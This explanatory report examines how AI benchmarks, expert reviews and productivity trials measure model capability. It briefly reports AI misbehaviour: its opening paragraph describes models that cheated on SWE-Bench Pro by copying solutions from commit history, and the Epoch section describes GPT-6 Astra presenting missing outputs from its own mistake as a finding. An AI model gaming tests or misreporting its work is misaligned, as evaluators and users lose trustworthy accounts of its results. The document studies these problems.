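Artificial Analysis had already stopped using SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that the firm removed a hard subset of the test from its index of coding tests and added another test, DeepSWE. According to The Decoder, it did so because models could cheat. Some had found the correct solution in the project's commit history, the record of all past changes to its code, and copied it. To prevent this when it runs SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off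 network access.

Replacing one of the index's tests changed the order of the models as well as their scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex coding tool, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro subset, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. This does not establish which order was right, since the tests also differ in the kind of work they require.

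Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in the index after about four months with FrontierCode, which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's change. The current version uses unpublished tasks and gives a model no credit for an attempt in which it looked up the original solution. The index also includes an updated version of Terminal-Bench, whose makers corrected graders that had rejected valid solutions.

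### Retests with fresh questions

In mathematics and reasoning, researchers can separate ability from memory by using questions written after a developer collected its training data. In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ran a simple check of this kind by testing GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems in the easy category added before September 5, 2021, but none of those added later. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, notes that this suggests GPT-4 had memorised the older problems and their answers.

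Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of questions similar to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. They conclude that contamination probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but not necessarily of the "logical reasoning" that people have inferred from it.

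These findings come from older models and do not mean that the best current ones depend on memorised questions. A more recent check is the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest for high-school students with six problems that each require a full proof. It took place on March 21 and 22, after the cutoff for Claude Mythos Preview's training data. Anthropic reports a score of 97.6% for the model, compared with 95.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.3% for its own earlier Claude Opus 4.6. By June, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 99.8%.

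Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers. Anthropic followed a method from MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests. Gemini rewrote each proof, three models graded it, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the graders were Anthropic models, which may have favoured Mythos Preview, but the third, Gemini, found no fault in 58 of the 60 proofs. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's grading was somewhat harsher than MathArena's, which gave the model 47.0%.

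A model cannot have memorised proofs of problems that nobody had yet published, so these scores are good evidence that the best models can now solve new olympiad problems. But developers can still build test-specific skill by training a model on decades of older olympiad problems. ArXivMath, another MathArena test, is less like a contest because it takes new problems each month from the summaries of recent research papers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.5% on it, which is well below its olympiad score but high for research-level questions.

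### Reviews of many benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how researchers design AI benchmarks in general. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then removed clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its creators claimed.

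About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Exact matching was the most common scoring method. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used it at least partly, while 13.0% used human ratings. In 16.0% of the papers, the results included the uncertainty in the scores or statistical tests comparing models.

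The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%, and Anthropic's April table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by one or two of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of similar coding problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Comparing models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a lead of 0.3 points is too small to show which model is better, even without the 82 faulty tasks.

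The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently examined a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, including some in recent product announcements. A missing definition or statistical test is a weakness in a paper, but it does not by itself make the benchmark's scores wrong.

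Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reviewed criticism of benchmarks rather than the benchmarks themselves. They had a practical reason, since the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They started with a well-known critical paper from 2021, then followed its references and the papers that cited it. This gave them about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The views in the review are the researchers' own, not the Commission's.

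One review sorts criticism of AI benchmarks into nine overlapping groups. Five concern the tests themselves: poor data and documentation, weak construct validity, narrow coverage, saturation, and risks nobody has thought to test for. The other four concern the people and institutions around the tests: commercial pressure, gaming, neglect of the social setting, and the habit of adopting a benchmark because others already cite it.

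In one of their examples, a model appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it was recognising the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains are useless for diagnosing untreated patients, who don't have them yet. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

Eriksson and colleagues selected papers for being critical, so their review shows what can go wrong with benchmarks but not how often. Some of the studies they cite give counts. One examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with the scripts needed to reproduce their results. Another, from October 2024, looked at 30 models and found that developers had reported how much the training data overlapped with the test data for only nine of them.

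## Models' work judged by professional standards

An automated grader can confirm that a patch passes hidden tests. A project's maintainer may still send the patch back if it is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or causes trouble in another part of the program, because other people will have to read the code and build on it for years. In most paid work, a client or manager similarly decides whether the result is good enough to use. Several groups have asked people with relevant experience to judge what AI models produce.

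### The same patches, graded twice

A study METR published in March 2026 offers the cleanest comparison because it grades the same code in two ways. METR collected patches that five models wrote for SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's runs of the benchmark. Four of the models are Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the fifth is OpenAI's GPT-5.

METR then recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed. They worked on GitHub, to keep the process close to ordinary code review, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested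 changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far each patch had got towards being ready to merge into the project's official code.

Some conditions favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real contributor would usually have to write, and removed debugging files the models left behind. On the other hand, the maintainers did not have the automatic checks that projects normally run on every proposed change, because METR could not keep these working on old versions of the code.

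Maintainers differ in taste, and a strict one may reject good work from anybody. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. METR took this as a sign that the final decision is partly subjective.

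It therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, meaning the model did half as well as the human contributors. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' scores from the automated grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Those two gaps imply that, on average, the models passed the automated grader on roughly 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjusting for strict reviewers. Someone who reads the benchmark score as the share of issues a model can resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction would overestimate that share by a factor of about 2.5, or about 1.7 with the adjustment.

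The size of the allowance is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% has a standard error of almost 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. A model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 62% if the true rate were 55%, but 42% if it were 81%. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

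METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch the automated grader had failed. OpenAI's audit is a reason to doubt this, since many of the tasks it examined had tests that reject correct code. METR checked the assumption using the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found that the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one task. The sample is small, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If maintainers would merge a tenth of the patches that fail the grader, the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

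The maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests but did not solve the problem, and others that broke code elsewhere in the project. They also rejected working patches for poor quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's standards. The faults in newer models' patches were less serious. The automated grader passed 51 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60 from Claude Opus 4, yet the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly rose. On many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them with code that the maintainers found badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, which the hidden tests don't measure. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, about as many as Opus 4, but the maintainers found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

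METR has only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), so chance could explain the difference. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the score. Five models released within about 15 months are too few to settle the question.

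The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review and resubmit it. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems with style and project standards, and it does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The study covers no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may write code that maintainers like better.

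The repairs were also small, with the human patches in METR's sample averaging about 17 lines of code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on 18 issues that took maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, where the human changes averaged more than 500 lines. That comparison can't show how the gap changes with the size of the task, because METR's own staff reviewed the work of a single model.

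### Freelance projects

Hidden tests can check code in a software project, but most occupations have no equivalent. No simple program can decide whether an engagement ring looks right or an advertisement suits its voiceover, so benchmarks built from such work depend on human judges.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that clients had commissioned on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. According to Brand and Burnham, each freelancer who supplied them had worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on the site. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, music and data analysis. Half of the projects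 took the freelancer 11.5 hours or less, but some very long ones raise the average to about 29 hours.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and any files that came with it, such as photographs or a recording. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent meets that standard. In the original evaluations, three people judged each project.

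When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives much higher rates for the leading models of mid-2026. The last column below shows each rate as a number of projects.

| Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
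| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Early news reports put Fable 5's rate at 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, and 新智元 notes that the rate would have been 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22. That would still have been far ahead of the other models. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best current models may do better.

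Part of the rise comes from the harness. Each agent now has up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor if needed, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The organisers have also added a critic, a separate AI agent that opens each deliverable and checks it against the brief as a demanding client would. The working agent revises the deliverable until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

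The early scores probably understated what the models of 2025 could do, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models improved. But Opus 4.8 completed about half as many projects as Fable 5 in the same harness, though with a smaller budget. The organisers set the budgets so that agents would rarely run out of money, so the smaller budget is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

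The published examples show how projects fail. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a pointed oval stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of the new design in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude. Another client supplied a scanned plan and photographs of a home and asked for a measured floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a rough, misshapen block with no surface detail. The Center for AI Safety judges that a client would not accept any of the three Fable 5 deliverables it published.

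Human evaluation is expensive, so the organisers also built an automated judge. This was an AI agent that opened both versions of a project in the relevant programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the 3.3% that human evaluators had given them. Then they tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
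|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge more than doubled both scores. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shape to notice a fake like the bathroom picture, and current agents are often poor at using 3D software. An AI judge therefore tends to miss faults that come from its own weaknesses. It still ranked the models in almost the same order as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its scores could have been used to choose between models, but they would have badly overstated how much freelance work the models could take over.

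On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates stay level or rise slightly as projects get longer. They would fall steadily if mistakes added up over the steps of a job, as in the earlier calculation. Models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't do some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. Each model had at most 38 successes, so there could be a modest trend that the data don't show, but across such different fields, the type of work evidently matters more than its length.

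Researchers at MIT tested models on tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the duties in each occupation, and found that success rates also fell as tasks got longer, but only slowly. If that holds generally, models will get better at tasks of every length at about the same time. They will start to succeed at long tasks in a job before they master all the short ones, and will keep failing at some of each.

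### Office tasks in 44 occupations

In February 2026, the best score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on OpenAI's GDPval. GDPval covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. OpenAI chose them from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. About five experts contributed to each of the 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, the supervisor of a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports into a report on an insurance claim. In another, a government service representative replies to a question about a retirement savings plan.

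Experts then compare the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer or call it a tie. They preferred the work of GPT-5.2 Pro, the top model at the time, in 60% of comparisons and rated it equal in another 14%, which gives the score of 74%.

The standard GPT-5.2 model at its highest effort setting won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%, for a total of 71%. It was 10 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro in outright wins but only 3 points behind in wins and ties combined. Brand and Burnham consider the combined figure more informative, because on some tasks a good human answer leaves little room for improvement.

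A firm could not necessarily hand over 74% of the work to a model that scores 74%, because it would not know in advance which answers would be worse than an employee's, or how much worse. A report that reads less smoothly and a price quote with the wrong total each count as one loss, although the quote could lose the firm a customer. It is also unclear how the experts reached their preferences. Favouring whichever document looks better is easier than checking the figures, as a paying customer would. Brand and Burnham could not find out what OpenAI does to make the experts judge like customers.

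OpenAI also ran the comparisons, and it tested different developers' models in different ways. It gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, as in ChatGPT. It tested Claude through Anthropic's public website and did not describe how it ran Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. The scores are therefore better for comparing a model with human professionals than for comparing different developers' models.

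Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, with the same harness for every model. In February 2026 it ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.2, so 74% may not have been the best any model could do at the time. GDPval-AA uses Gemini 3 Pro as its judge. It compares models only with each other, so it can't show how often they match a person.

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, human judges decided whether the model's work was at least as good as a professional's, so the standard can't account for much of the difference. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that produces documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of work on images, video and 3D models, which AI models generally handle less well than text, and its projects took people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks.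 Some of the software that freelancers use for this work doesn't run on Linux, so the agents had to use other programs. To predict how a model would do in its own business, a firm would have to find out which test its work resembles.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

By early 2026 models had matched human experts on GDPval, but Epoch AI saw only muted effects on the economy. As a less rigorous alternative, it proposed giving AI the tasks its staff regularly do and asking whether they would use the results. In February one of its researchers tried this with three tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and the AI failed all of them.

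One of the tasks was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable settings. Anthropic's Claude Code quickly produced a working page, but many of its forecasts differed greatly from the original's, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios. Another task was to write a newsletter article from survey data. Claude Opus 4.5's draft omitted some of the survey's questions and had no graphs. After two rounds of feedback totaling about 40 comments, the researcher still thought it would be easier to start again than to repair the draft. He estimated a 5% chance that AI could write such an article by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

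Epoch AI later expanded this into a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

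In the October results reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. The models did best on coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear. They did worse when they had to pick up a style from examples or decide for themselves what mattered. Fable 5.1 studied many of Epoch AI's published graphics and then produced a chart so crowded with information that it was hard to read, while a human designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one.

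A manager would still send back work that meets 65% of a rubric. Suppose the rubric for a report has 20 items and the model meets 13. The manager doesn't know which 7 it missed, so has to check all 20. If an employee would have taken eight hours to write the report, and checking the model's version takes two hours and correcting it takes three, using the model saves three hours. But if the fault is in the experiment behind the report, the employee may have to run the experiment again, which would use up the time saved.

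GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their response length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, instead of correcting the limit. Its write-up could have met every rubric item on layout and clarity and still reached the wrong main conclusion.

A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may have met mostly the easier items. The models could suggest promising research questions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. If models meet the hardest items last, going from 90% to 100% could take longer than going from 65% to 90%.

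Epoch AI hands a task over only when a model can meet the full standard, which has happened once. The test originally included making a basic chart from data. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in a single attempt most of the time, so Epoch AI removed the task from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work. The 65% average therefore excludes the task the models did best. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks as it automates them, the average could stay the same for years while its staff hand over more of their work.

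*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in November met the standard for an employee either. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model.

The scores are weak evidence about office work in general, because eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample and Epoch AI's staff may be stricter than most employers. METR's maintainers, after all, rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. The models also had to finish their work without comments from colleagues, which employees rarely do. The errors are more informative than the average score, because any employer would reject an experiment that failed for a technical reason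 without its author noticing.

### What these tests leave out

Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review covers GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor based on investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
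| Judge | Human experts, comparing with a person's work | AI model, using a rubric | Human experts, comparing with a person's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Only the Remote Labor Index uses work that someone had paid for. Experts made up the tasks for the other two, and Mercor used language models to make its tasks harder. A score of 30% on APEX-Agents may therefore understate how well models would do on a banker's or lawyer's ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index is also biased, because its organisers kept only projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, which excludes a great deal of remote work.

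Brand and Burnham also wonder how much care went into the tasks. Freelancers received $41 on average for each old project they gave to the Remote Labor Index, and the pay for writing GDPval and APEX-Agents tasks isn't public. Experts with little incentive may leave out details that make a job difficult in practice. The organisers also remove confidential and personal information, which can make the material simpler than what an employee would see.

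Some GDPval tasks are getting easier with time. More than half of the benchmark's tasks involve research, usually on the live web, and about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. An expert who wrote that analysis in advance had to forecast prices, but a model tested now can look them up.

The largest omission, described earlier, is that the model can't consult anyone while it works. A real client often learns what they want only after seeing a first draft. Brand and Burnham therefore expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany more useful AI assistants, but they don't think a perfect score would show that a model could replace a worker.

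They compare the likely effect with what coding agents have already done to programming. People would spend less time producing documents, designs and analyses themselves, and more time planning the work, delegating it to AI and checking the results. None of the three benchmarks measures how long that checking takes.

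## Trials and field data on people using the models

Trials and field data, unlike GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, measure what people achieve with a model, so the results also depend on the user and the workplace. A model can save hours for an employee who knows which tasks to give it but waste the time of one who has to rewrite everything it produces.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran on real work. Earlier experiments had found that programmers finished coding tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but those tasks were artificial. In one experiment, programmers wrote a very basic web server, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

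METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real issues to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose, for each issue, whether the programmer could use any AI tools they liked, including none, or had to work without generative AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

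METR randomly assigned the issues on which programmers could use AI, since they would otherwise tend to use it where they expected it to help most. METR also had them define the issues in advance, so AI couldn't improve the result merely by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

The programmers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

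Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complex, and the models were often unreliable and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The programmers were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help. The first two reasons would not apply to someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues say AI could make such work much faster.

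One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found the slowdown plausible for "a selected kind of tasks" but did not consider the study clean or unambiguous. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study included only 16 programmers. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from tasks taking 2% longer to tasks taking 39% longer.

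### The follow-up of February 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when programmers had started to use more autonomous tools such as Claude Code. It involved 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Group | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
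| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Returning programmers in METR's follow-up took 18% less time on tasks with AI. METR calls this "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown because the figure is the percentage change in time. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticises posts that presented this as research showing an 18% productivity boost. Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

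METR considers the data unreliable and the estimates probably too low, mainly because the people who expected the most from AI didn't take part. More programmers than before refused to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

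Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and six hours on each of the other five, or 35% of the total time. If the programmer submits only the tasks on which AI would save one hour each, the estimated saving falls to 10%.

Other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

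TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the data were missing and that AI helped more in the missing half. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect, and no analysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

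### Time saved and value added

Because trials that forbid AI have become harder to run, METR has also tried easier methods. In one, METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. Across the seven people in the study, the estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as each person actually spent.

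METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on productivity gains. The records leave out work people do without AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done overall. People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. When one employee reviewed eight pieces of their own work, these tasks made up about 47% of the time the work would have taken without AI.

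The same study gives a reason to think METR's trials understated the gains. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the trials timed each issue separately. If a programmer supervises two agents at once and each takes an hour, the programmer finishes two tasks in that hour, but timing each task separately may show no saving.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about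 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical of technical workers.

### Medical advice for the public

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may not know which ones to mention, and they can't check the answer the way programmers can check a model's code by running it. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this problem in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

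Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves as the patient. They chose one of five actions, ranging from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors supplied the lists of relevant conditions used to mark the answers. Three groups each had a different chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most relied on web searches or their own knowledge.

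The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how the models did alone with what they said to participants:

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | With a user: mentioned a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

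The participants did much worse than the models had done alone. With each model, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and named relevant conditions more often.

The table shows that part of the loss happened during the conversation. Models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time when they relied on what a user told them. The rest of the loss came afterwards, when users left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly higher than the share for the models' suggestions.

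The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Medical training does not necessarily enable people to use AI well. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another experiment, AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays, although it outperformed them on its own.

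The trial ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are far more capable than the three it used. It is unclear how much users would benefit from that improvement. The participants were also not ill, and a person with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or less carefully because of the pain.

### A company that doubled its output

Field data can cover many more people than a trial, over a longer time, but those people choose when to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit how much AI they could use.

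Active programmers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month each before the announcement and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and fixes rose at least as fast as the total, so programmers probably weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target for pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

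To estimate AI's share of the increase, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. By this estimate, AI raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all the programmers at the same time, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. Estimates of the average gain after a programmer starts using AI also vary with the method, from about 14% to 42%.

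The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced programmers worked on large, mature projects and AI did not speed them up.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, as automated reviewers took over much of the work. The company is close to a best case, according to He and colleagues, because it paid for unlimited AI and had many new repositories.

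### From code to released software

Merged pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub through to the release of finished versions of their software. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised:

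| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. For example, if writing code takes 40 of the 100 hours behind each release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, those 40 hours shrink to about 14. The release then takes about 74 hours, so a programmer can finish 35% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 60 hours would limit the increase to 67%.

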